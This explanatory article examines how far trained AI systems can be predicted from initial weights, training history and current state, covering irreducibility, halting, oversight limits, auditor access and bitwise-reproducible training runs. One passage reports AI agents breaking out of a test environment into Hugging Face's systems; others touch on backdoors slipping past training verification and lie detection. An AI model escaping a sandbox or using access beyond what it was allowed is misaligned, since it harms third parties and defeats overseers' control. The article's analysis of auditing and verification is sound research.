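# How far a complex AI system can be predicted from its starting state and its history

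## Determinism, reproducibility and predictability

Most AI systems now in use, including the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, get their behaviour from training rather than having it written by engineers. Engineers write a program with a very large number of adjustable values, choose starting points for them, and run a procedure that repeatedly changes them using example data. Everything the finished system does follows from its starting values and whatever has acted on it since, so a person can partly predict its behaviour from these. How well they can do so depends on what they know, how much they can compute, and which fact about the system they want to predict.

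The French mathematician Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which he developed from a lecture of 1795, imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and that can analyse all these data. Nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. It would need a complete description of one moment and the capacity to calculate from it, but no record of earlier events.

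In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) applied this idea to machines. A digital computer jumps from one definite state to another, and its last state and its input together determine the next, so predicting it is "rather nearer to practicability" than predicting Laplace's universe. Later in the paper, Turing proposed producing an intelligent machine by teaching a simple one, and he named three things that bring a mind to its present condition: its initial state, its education, and its other experience. He added that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent, a description that also fits AI developers today.

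### Training as a repeated update

The adjustable values are the system's weights, or parameters. In a language model, they determine how the program turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The sequence of batches is the data order. The starting weights are usually random and the software usually shuffles the data, but a computer normally derives these random choices by fixed arithmetic from a single number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same choices.

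Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write all this as one map applied over and over. With the data spelled out, a single step is

θₜ = T(θₜ₋₁; dₜ, ξₜ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, dₜ is the batch at step t, and ξₜ collects whatever else can vary at that step: random draws, and differences in rounding between one run of the hardware and another. Put each step inside the next, and the weights after N steps are

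θ_N = T( … T(T(θ₀; d₁, ξ₁); d₂, ξ₂) … ; d_N, ξ_N)

The initial weights θ₀ and the ordered sequence of data, random draws and rounding together determine the final weights. If that sequence stays the same, the final weights depend only on θ₀. Kwok and colleagues use this to study how a small change to the weights affects the result.

Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. His answer was that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold for a limited time. In the formula, the map T is the permanent rule, which is the same at every step, and θ is what learning changes.

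After training, a model's weights usually stay constant while people use it, but its context varies. The context is the text the model is working on at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. The model computes probabilities for the next word, and the software picks a word, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The software usually picks by sampling, a random draw weighted by the probabilities, so two people can put the same question to the same weights and get different replies.

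### History and current state

A learner small enough to work by hand shows what the formula implies. It has one weight, w, which starts at 0. Each lesson supplies a target y, and the update

w ← w + 0.5(y − w)

moves w half of the way to the target. The learner has one question to answer, and it answers "yes" if w is above 0.4 and "no" otherwise.

A model with a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to each training target, can give opposite answers after training on the same two targets in a different order. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight rises to 0.5 and falls to 0.25, and the model answers "no". If they are 0 and then 1, the weight stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5, and the model answers "yes". For any starting weight w₀ and targets y₁ and y₂, the final weight is w = 0.25w₀ + 0.25y₁ + 0.5y₂, so the second target counts twice as much as the first. Someone who knows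 the starting weight and knows that the targets were 1 and 0 cannot predict the answer without also knowing their order.

Someone who can read w can predict the answer without knowing the start or the order of the lessons. If w is 0.25, the answer is "no". The start and order cannot be worked out from that value, because a learner that started at 1 and then had the target 0 twice also ends at 0.25. From then on, the two learners will respond identically to every question and every further lesson.

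Predicting a system exactly from its initial state requires its full history, including every training batch and random draw in order, but predicting it exactly from its current state requires no history. The current state includes the weights, the context, any stored memory and, if training will continue, the running averages that many training procedures carry from one step to the next. The predictor also needs any future inputs, such as the next question, tool result and random draw. With all of this information, the predictor can get the answer in advance by running a copy of the system on the same question.

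A system that keeps learning, or that saves notes from earlier conversations, keeps adding to its history. Suppose someone correctly reads the little learner's weight as 0.5 and predicts "yes". If the learner then has one more lesson with target 0, its weight falls to 0.25 and the prediction is wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes anticipating AI performance and safety as a research field, accounts for this by making every prediction in its general mathematical definition conditional on the whole sequence of past interactions. The sequence can be left out only for memoryless cases, such as a language model with a fixed context.

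### Three properties that are easy to confuse

A computation is deterministic if the same state and the same inputs always give the same result. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives identical bits on different hardware, which a deterministic computation may fail to do because two chips can round the same sum differently. A quantity is predictable if a particular predictor can state its value to a specified accuracy before observing it. Determinism and bitwise reproducibility are properties of the computation alone, but predictability also depends on who is predicting and what they want to know.

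A pseudorandom generator can be deterministic without being predictable. It uses fixed arithmetic to stretch a short seed into a long string of bits, so the same seed always gives the same string. This holds on any machine, because whole-number arithmetic needs no rounding. But as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the output of a strong generator looks truly random to any observer who lacks the seed and has only polynomial time, meaning computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. In the cryptographic definition, no such observer can tell the output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, none can guess the next bit from all the earlier ones noticeably better than chance.

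The existence of such generators is a conjecture, though modern cryptography relies on it, and the generators in ordinary training software need not meet the standard. An observer with unlimited computing power could also predict the string by trying every seed, which for a 128-bit seed means about 3 × 10³⁸ trials. Whether the string is predictable therefore depends on what the observer knows and can compute, not on the string itself.

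A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and each toss is truly random, no amount of computing will predict the next toss with certainty. But the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will fall within one percentage point of 70% about 97 times in 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes from such considerations that, for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism have no logical connection. The philosopher Karl Popper, however, defined determinism in terms of predictability, and Laplace's passage can be read the same way. Separating the two is more useful for judging AI systems, because "the system is deterministic" and "we know what it will do" need quite different evidence.

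*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* puts the dependence on the predictor into a formula. Fix a budget b, and let F_b be the family of predictors that stay within it. The unpredictability of an outcome V, given the history H, is then

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

Here p̂ is a predictor's forecast, stated as probabilities, v is the actual outcome, and S is a penalty that is smallest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Q is the lowest average penalty that any predictor within the budget can achieve. If the system is deterministic and F_b contains every computable function, Q is zero, although according to the paper, finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. For the single toss of the 70% coin, with squared error as the penalty, Q stays at 0.21 however large the budget. A bad score can therefore come from real chance or from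 a predictor that is too weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### What limits a predictor, and who has what

The limits on a predictor are of three kinds: computing power, memory and access.

Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he did not calculate enough to decide what to expect, or calculated in a hurry. He blamed the belief that machines cannot surprise us on an assumption that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all of its consequences. The assumption fails for θ₀ and the full history, because someone who knows both still has to do a training run to work out the consequences.

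Turing also said that a computer could mimic any other discrete machine only if it had enough storage and speed. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits. The weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up over a trillion. That figure covers only the model's current state, not its history.

In Turing's best-known example, the only obstacle to prediction is lack of access to the program. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Someone with the program could patiently work out any reply, but someone without it could test only about 16 billion of the roughly 10¹⁶ possible inputs in a thousand years, at two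 seconds each. Turing gave no proof that prediction from the replies was impossible, but the pseudorandom generator gives his point a precise form.

The developer of a modern AI system has the current weights, since it runs the model, but how much of the training history it has depends on what it recorded. Someone who downloads published weights can run the model at will, but seldom has the training data and hardly ever knows the order in which it was used. An ordinary chatbot user has neither the weights nor the training history. They have only their own side of the context, and often can't see the instructions the developer placed before it.

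Outside auditors fall in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as seeing only a system's outputs. White-box access covers the weights, internal activity and architecture (how the weights combine), and so provides most of the current state. What the paper calls outside-the-box access covers such things as training data, source code and logs, and so provides much of the history. The paper reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

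Outside evaluators' access to AI systems widened in the autumn of 2026, but gaps remained. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Customer data and model architecture stay off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data is a large part of what has acted on a deployed system, and architecture is part of any full description of its state. The public gets less access than METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot share openly. OpenAI promised four outside assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including training data and saved copies of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens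 AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can withhold information from at least one of the four on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Investigators who are given a system's records still face other limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could not query the main model involved. They received only part of the history, but by their own account, quoted in Mother Jones, it contained so much recorded activity that they had to delegate heavily to AI agents with worse judgment than human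 researchers.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more of one resource can make up for less of another by training small neural networks as stand-in auditors and varying the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, queries and size mattered more than access. For catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer made most of the difference. One resource can therefore sometimes substitute for another, at least at this scale. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers trained for the study, and the trade-offs could be very different for a frontier model. The stand-in auditors were also estimating a summary figure or sorting replies into two classes, which is easier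 than exact prediction. If a system uses a strong pseudorandom generator, no feasible number of extra observations makes up for not knowing the seed.

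## What a predictor smaller than the system cannot do

Several mathematical results limit what a predictor can do if it has less computing power, memory or access than exact prediction needs. Most of the proofs are sound, but many assume unlimited memory or cover every possible program at once, whereas someone overseeing a trained network has to predict one finite system. Some writers still cite these results as proof that AI systems are unpredictable.

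### Systems without a shortcut

The learner with one weight, which moves halfway to each target, is easy to predict far ahead. If every target is the same number y, its weight after N lessons is

w_N = y + 0.5ᴺ(w₀ − y)

so a person can find the weight after 1,000 lessons without working through the first 999. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut of this kind, meaning that no method finds its state after N steps much faster than running it for N steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most processes with non-trivial behaviour are irreducible.

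Wolfram studied the question with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. If the row starts with a single black cell, the pattern can grow by one cell on each side per step, so reaching row n by running the automaton can take about n² cell updates. Under rule 158, every row follows a simple repeating pattern, so a program can write row n directly in about n operations. A table with eight entries defines rule 30, but nobody knew a general shortcut for it when Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten examined it in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011).

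The informal definition has a loophole, because a method could avoid the system's exact states and still pass through thinly disguised versions of them. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, close it as follows. Take a sequence f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, such as the successive rows of an automaton. The sequence is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n must produce along the way, in order, data from which one fixed further program can quickly recover each earlier value. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible, as n grows, beside the average time per step of the best step-by-step calculation. They then prove that for an irreducible sequence

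T_step(n) ≤ c · T(n) for all large n

where T_step is the running time of the best step-by-step calculation, T is the running time of any other program that computes the sequence, and c is a constant. No program can therefore beat step-by-step calculation by more than a constant factor. A constant factor can still matter in practice. Someone whose computer is ten times as fast as the system's can run the same steps and have the result early. Someone with a slower computer cannot keep up.

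This definition concerns an infinite sequence and a single program that computes all of it. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any one result just prints that result. A language model with fixed weights and a maximum context length has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a table could hold all its output probabilities. The formal definition therefore does not apply to a single finite network, although the table would not help a real predictor, who would have to run the model to fill it in. Proving that any explicit object is irreducible was still an open problem when Zwirn and Delahaye wrote. Their candidates included rule 30 and the sequence of prime numbers, both far simpler than a language model.

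Zenil and colleagues prefer to treat irreducibility as a limit on knowledge, meaning that nobody has found a shortcut. To look for shortcuts, they ran every machine in a family of about three million tiny computers on 21 inputs, stopped each run after 1,000 steps, and had a sequence-finding program guess the outputs that had not yet appeared. In one case the known outputs were 3, 6, 9, 12, then a gap, then 18 and 21, and the program filled the gap with 15. The only sure way to check such a guess is to run the machine for longer.

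This reading suits trained networks better. Some networks certainly have exact shortcuts. For example, a predictor can leave out a unit whose output never affects the result. No general theorem gives the amount a predictor could save on a particular large model, so finding out requires studying that model. Even where no exact shortcut exists, large-scale features may be easier to predict, as the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found for some automata thought to be irreducible.

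### What halting and time hierarchy prove

The halting problem is to write a program H that always reports correctly whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing showed that H cannot exist. If it did, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops forever if H predicts that D stops and stops if H predicts that D loops, so H would be wrong either way. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) also cites Rice's theorem, which extends the result to almost any question about what a program computes, such as whether it will ever produce a specific output.

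The proof only works for programs with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with b bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ᵇ states. If it has not stopped after 2ᵇ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Running it for 2ᵇ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops. This takes about a million steps for 20 bits. For the trillion bits of a large language model, the question is still decidable, but running that many steps would take far too long.

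The theorem also rules out only a single method that works for every program. There is often a method that works for a given program. For example, a chatbot will certainly stop if its software cuts off every reply at a fixed length.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when given enough extra time. For an input of length n, for example, some problems can be solved in about n²(log n)² steps but not in about n². Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that no one can speed up a universal machine (one that can imitate any other machine from its description) by more than a factor of about (log n)².

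The theorem limits general-purpose predictors, which must accept every possible program and cannot do much better than run the one they receive. Predicting a single network is easier, because a predictor built for it can exploit any regularities the network has. The theorem also describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit. Zenil and colleagues observe that this kind of measure cannot classify one machine with one fixed input.

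In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to apply these general results to individual agents and argues that any truly autonomous system must have undecidable behaviour. Azadi counts a system as autonomous if it has internal states that its immediate inputs do not fully determine, generates actions from its own internal logic, and can read from and write to its environment. In the proof, Azadi sets up such an agent to imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The agent's internal states act as the machine's control unit, and the environment as its unlimited memory tape. Predicting whether the agent will ever reach a certain state is then as hard as the halting problem.

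The proof's weak step is choosing the agent's internal logic to match the universal machine, because a given agent already has its own logic. A device with one bit of memory that alternately writes 0 and 1 into its environment seems to meet all three conditions, yet its behaviour is always predictable. The proof therefore shows that some agents of this form have undecidable behaviour, but not that all do.

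The theorem also assumes an unlimited tape, which Azadi lists as a limitation under unbounded resources. An AI agent that can save files has far more storage than its context provides, but the amount is still finite, and Azadi's first lemma states that questions about finite automata are decidable. The undecidable question is whether the agent will ever do something, with no time limit, while an overseer usually wants to know about the next action or the next month. Azadi does not apply the theorem to AI. He holds that artificial systems cannot have genuine autonomy, and recommends external controls and rigorous verification for them.

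### Too little memory

The limit on memory comes from counting, and it does apply to finite systems. A predictor with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. Call two outcomes of training behaviourally different if at least one future input would bring out different responses. If the possible histories lead to M behaviourally different outcomes, a predictor that must be right about all of them needs

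b ≥ log₂ M

If a predictor has fewer bits than the system, at least two histories that lead to different behaviour must leave the predictor in the same state. It will then make the same forecast for both, and on some input that forecast will be wrong for one of them.

Suppose a system learns ten unrelated yes-or-no facts and may later be asked about any one of them. It can end up in 1,024 states that lead to different behaviour, but a predictor with nine bits of memory has only 512 states, so it cannot always be right. If the predictor stores the first nine facts and guesses the tenth, it is right 95% of the time when both the facts and the questions are random. Its accuracy drops to 50% if users ask only about the tenth fact. The counting argument rules out perfect prediction across all histories and questions, but the predictor's error rate depends on which ones come up.

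The argument also assumes that the predictor can use only what it has stored. A predictor that can look things up in the system's logs can effectively add the logs to its own memory. One that knows in advance which fact it will be asked about needs to store only one bit.

Better coding does not avoid the limit if every history is equally likely. Zwirn and Delahaye give the standard result that fewer than a fraction 2⁻ᵖ of all n-bit strings have a description shorter than n − p bits, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But actual training histories are not typical strings. Human text is repetitive and compresses well, and a predictor can replace billions of pseudorandom draws with the short seed that generated them, though it must then compute them again.

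A predictor that can store a full copy of a language model's weights, context and settings has enough memory for exact prediction. It is harder to say whether half as many bits would be enough. The count M may be far smaller than the number of possible sets of weights, because many sets produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the stored numbers but not the model's function. The counting argument gives no useful number until someone can estimate how many different behaviours training could have produced.

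### Learning from the outside

A predictor may have plenty of memory and computing power but see only a system's inputs and outputs. The mathematician Edward Moore studied this situation in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He proved that for some machines, any two states can be told apart by some test, but no test on a single copy is sure to reveal which state the machine started in.

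A machine with three states, two buttons and a lamp is enough to show how. Pressing either button turns the lamp on or off and sends the machine to state A.

| Starting state | Lamp after button 0 | Lamp after button 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | off | A |
| B | off | off | A |
| C | on | on | A |

Button 0 separates A from B, button 1 separates A from C, and either button separates B from C. But suppose the machine starts in A. Pressing button 0 turns the lamp on, which would also have happened from C. Pressing button 1 turns it off, which would also have happened from B. Either way, the machine is now in state A, and no further test can recover where it began.

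The experimenter in this example can still predict everything the machine does next, because they know it is now in A, but they can't find out how it would have responded to the other button. With two copies in the same starting state, they could press a different button on each and identify that state immediately. An evaluator who has a model's weights and a saved context can do the same, since every test can start from the same point. But if an agent remembers earlier sessions and the evaluator can't reset it, each test changes the agent.

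Moore also showed that for any finite experiment on a machine, some different machine would have given the same results. For example, a combination lock may respond the same way to every wrong sequence of digits, so a tester who has not entered the right one cannot tell it from a lock that never opens.

If a machine is known to have at most n states and the tester can always return it to its starting state, the tester can in principle identify all of its behaviour exactly by trying every input sequence of length 2n − 1. For a machine with ten states and ten possible inputs, the tester would have to try 10¹⁹ sequences. This applies to finite networks, but only as a worst case, for a tester who knows nothing else about the machine.

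The Austrian-American cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster attributed the difficulty to history. He called a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input, and non-trivial if its own operation changes its internal state, so that its response to an input depends on what came before. He argued that an outside observer could not in practice work out the rules of a non-trivial machine, and supported this by counting the possible machines.

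A machine with four possible inputs and two possible outputs is trivial if its output depends only on its current input, and there are only 2⁴ = 16 such machines. If the machine also has 16 internal states, there are 64 combinations of state and input. For each combination, the designer can choose either output and any of the 16 next states, which gives 32⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, different rule tables.

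The large number of tables does not by itself make a machine unpredictable, because 320 observations would find the right table if each ruled out half of those remaining. Moore's results are a more serious obstacle to prediction, because they show that an observer cannot always find tests that divide the possibilities so evenly.

A language model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations is close to a trivial machine, if the whole context counts as the input. The same context always gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding. The difficulty for an outside tester is the number of possible contexts. If the system keeps notes between conversations, it becomes non-trivial, and a tester who cannot read the notes does not know which state they are testing.

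### Forecasts that change the result

Someone who knows everything about a system may still be unable to tell it a correct forecast of its own behavior. Consider a program that reads a forecast of its own yes-or-no answer and then gives the opposite answer. A forecaster who knows how the program responds to each possible input can predict it perfectly if they keep the forecast to themselves, but any forecast they give the program will be wrong. Putting a forecast into a language model's context also changes the state that the forecast was about.

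A forecast can be correct even if the system sees it and reacts to it. If the system answers r(f) after seeing forecast f, the forecaster needs an f for which r(f) = f. Many systems have such an f, but the contrary program does not, because it never gives the forecast answer.

A forecast stated as a probability can be correct even when the system reacts to it. Suppose a system sees a forecast that puts the chance of "yes" at p, then answers "yes" with probability 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% is then correct, since 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. At least one such forecast exists whenever the true probability varies continuously with the announced one. It may not be very informative. For a system that answers "yes" with probability 1 − p, the only correct forecast is 50%.

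The American physicist David Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proves a related limit that does not require either machine to see the other's forecast. Take two computers that each give a yes-or-no answer and whose inputs people can set independently. Set the first to predict the second's answer, and set the second to predict the opposite of the first's answer. Writing "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, both can be right only if

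a = b and b = 1 − a

and no pair of answers satisfies this. At least one computer must be wrong, so two such computers cannot each be capable of predicting the other on every question.

The argument does not depend on infinite memory or on chaos, in which small errors grow rapidly, so it covers finite networks. It holds however fast the computer is, and even if the computer is given the right answer in advance. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) concludes that Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow error-free prediction. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) extends the same reasoning to observation, memory and control.

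The theorem places only a weak limit on oversight. It rules out two computers each predicting the other perfectly, but Wolpert also constructs pairs in which one does predict the other. Human overseers with good tools could in principle be the side that predicts. The proof also does not show how often errors occur, and the question that forces one is contrived.

A person can predict a deterministic system by running a copy of it, because the copy only needs to process the same input as the original. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which implies that no computer can reliably answer every question about its own copy. The contradiction behind the theorem arises when the original and the copy each have to forecast the other, and one of them has to report the opposite of its forecast.

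A system might also try to calculate how far ahead its own forecasts remain accurate. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) sketches a proof that no algorithmic agent can calculate this horizon for every deterministic environment in which small errors grow. As with halting, the proof would rule out only a general method. In a particular environment, an agent or its developers can estimate the horizon by comparing past forecasts with results.

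### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy claims that nobody can predict every action of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict all of the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no such person exists.

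A predictor who can work out a system's decisions in time, using only their own thinking, must be as intelligent as the system. For example, a chess player who always knew what a grandmaster would do in their position could play that move and be as strong as the grandmaster.

The step fails if the predictor can get the answer in some other way. Someone with a copy of the system can run it and read off the decision without being able to work it out themselves. Someone who works through the program with pencil and paper can also get the decision, though perhaps millions of years after the system has made it. A defender of the proof could reply that the person and the copy together are as intelligent as the system. That may be right, but then the proof shows only that a predictor and its equipment must together be as capable as the system. It doesn't show that people using computers cannot predict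 a system smarter than they are.

A system can surprise people without being smarter than them overall. Yampolskiy quotes a point from Arbital, an online reference site, that a less capable AI might search among options that people find hard to handle. He also mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know which move it would make each turn but could predict that it would try to win.

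A predictor can sometimes foresee the outcome of a more intelligent system's actions without foreseeing the actions themselves. Yampolskiy uses the name Vinge's Principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for the claim that a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. But he also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes." In chess, a player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate within ten moves. A beginner who knows this can predict that a strong program with the queen will win, even if they can't guess its next move.

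The beginner knows what the program is trying to do and that the opponent cannot stop it. If either is unknown, the forecast is much less secure. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by only three and a half games to two and a half, so its developers could not have been sure of the result beforehand. Outside games, the goal may also be in doubt. Yampolskiy notes that people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better, and that most routes to a desirable result are undesirable and unsafe, so an overseer can correctly predict that a system will complete its task without knowing whether it will do so safely.

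Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and other writers he cites think much more is possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people could at least rule out outcomes that the laws of physics forbid, however intelligent the system is. Those limits are firm, but they leave a very wide range of possible outcomes.

A forecaster must be able to state the possible outcomes to give them probabilities. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, call a process unprestatable if nobody can predict how its space of possibilities will develop. Their main examples are the evolution of the biosphere and some human art. They argue that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable.

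A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can produce at most 10⁵⁰⁰ different replies that are 100 fragments long, and a simple program could list them all if it had enough time. But the list would not include what happens when someone uses a reply. If a reply is software or advice that a person follows, its effects depend partly on what people invent in response, and Roli and colleagues think human invention is one of the areas where nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

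## Replaying a system's history exactly

Someone with no shortcut to the exact result of a training run can repeat the computation step by step from the initial state. This requires both a complete record of the run's history and arithmetic that gives the same bits every time. Ordinary AI software guarantees neither, but a developer can arrange both in advance. In 2026, the company Gensyn released a small language model along with everything needed to replay any step of its training.

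### How to check a training run

Suppose the developer of the learner with one weight claims that it started at 0, was given the targets 1 and then 0, and ended at 0.25. The developer also publishes the weight after each lesson, 0.5 and then 0.25. One checker starts from 0, applies the target 1 and gets 0.5. Another starts from the published 0.5, applies the target 0 and gets 0.25. Together they have confirmed the whole claim, although each repeated only one lesson, and they could work at the same time.

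The weights of a real model take up too much space to publish after every step, so the developer publishes a hash instead. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and with a good hash function it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. The developer also saves the full state from time to time, so that checkers have somewhere to start. These saved copies are checkpoints. The whole procedure has four steps:

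1. Record the initial weights (or the seed and code that generate them), the training data in order, the settings, and the exact software versions.
2. Fix everything that would otherwise vary between machines, above all the order in which the hardware adds numbers.
3. During the run, save a hash after every step and a checkpoint at regular intervals, including any running averages that the training procedure carries forward.
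4. To check a step, load the last checkpoint before it, repeat the computation up to and including that step, and compare the hashes.

A mismatch shows that something differed, but not what. If the arithmetic varies between machines, an honest developer's run will fail the check too. Checkers could accept small differences, but a dishonest developer could then hide changes within the tolerance. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues argue in *Open-1B* (2026) that earlier methods of verifying training could miss a backdoor (a hidden response to some trigger), because those methods give only probabilistic assurance and a developer can plant a backdoor with only a few training examples.

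### Why a seed is not enough

The seed fixes a run's random choices but not its rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number, a standard format for this kind of arithmetic, holds 24 significant binary digits. Around 10⁸, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. As a result,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

The same three numbers give different answers depending on which two the computer combines first.

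A language model's calculations consist largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into parts, works on them in parallel, and combines the results. Some kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) add each part as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between two runs on the same chip. Others use a fixed order, but a different one on each type of chip. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that two deterministic versions of the same kernel can therefore give different results.

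The order can also depend on a speed test, because many programs try several ways of splitting a sum and keep the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran such a search on three types of GPU, and it picked the same split on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the result changed for one of the nine.

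Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes of differences between machines, including when chips round. Many calculations multiply two numbers and add a third. Some chips round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while a fused multiply-add rounds only at the end. For example, with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0001.

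Chips also treat extremely small numbers differently. 32-bit numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ are called subnormal, and the computer stores them with reduced precision. Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, but ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Even dividing by 6 can give different results, because some software divides and some multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6.

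The same seed can produce different random numbers on different machines, because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each use their own generator. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers also depend on how the software divides the work. Gensyn uses a generator that calculates the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the number is the same whichever chip calculates it and whenever it does so.

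Data order causes a similar problem, because ordinary software may distribute the training examples differently when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn instead uses the seed and the list of files to define one long sequence of text, then cuts it into pieces of equal length before assigning them to GPUs. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a given piece, but not the step at which the model trains on it.

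Standard software only partly solves this problem. According to Yang and colleagues, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used program for training AI models, gives identical results only within one release on one platform, and it stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. Intel's mathematics library gives identical results only while the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of parallel threads all stay the same. Even updating the GPU's driver can change the bits in the results. The seed and the training code may therefore not be enough for an exact replay, and training can turn a difference in the last bit into a noticeably different model.

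### Open-1B

Gensyn built a library called RepOps, which performs each operation in the same order and with the same rounding on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Where the chips differ, the library has to match the most limited one. For example, it replaces subnormal numbers with zero on all of them because Apple's GPUs do.

Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The run used 48 GPUs in six machines and took 80,957 steps. Every random choice came from one seed, 42. Gensyn released the final model, the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and software for checking any step. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven segments, each starting from an earlier checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and Gensyn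 compared their hashes to confirm that each restart had worked.

An auditor with one device can check a step that originally ran on all 48 GPUs. For most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches per step. The auditor's device does the work of each GPU in turn:

1. It runs the first GPU's six batches in order and adds up their gradients. A gradient is a list showing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly.
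2. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, adding each result to a running total in a fixed order, and then takes the average.
3. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six results in the same pairs as the original cluster.
4. It averages the total, updates the weights, and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

If g₁ to g₆ are the results from the six machines, the order in the third stage is

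((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

The device adds each pair of results as soon as both are available, so it never has to store all six at once. Adding the six results from left to right would be mathematically equivalent, but could give different bits.

Reproducibility made training much slower. On six machines, RepOps processed 217,500 tokens a second and an optimised PyTorch version processed 1,136,000, about 5 times as many. On one machine, the figures were 42,100 and 288,000, so PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast.

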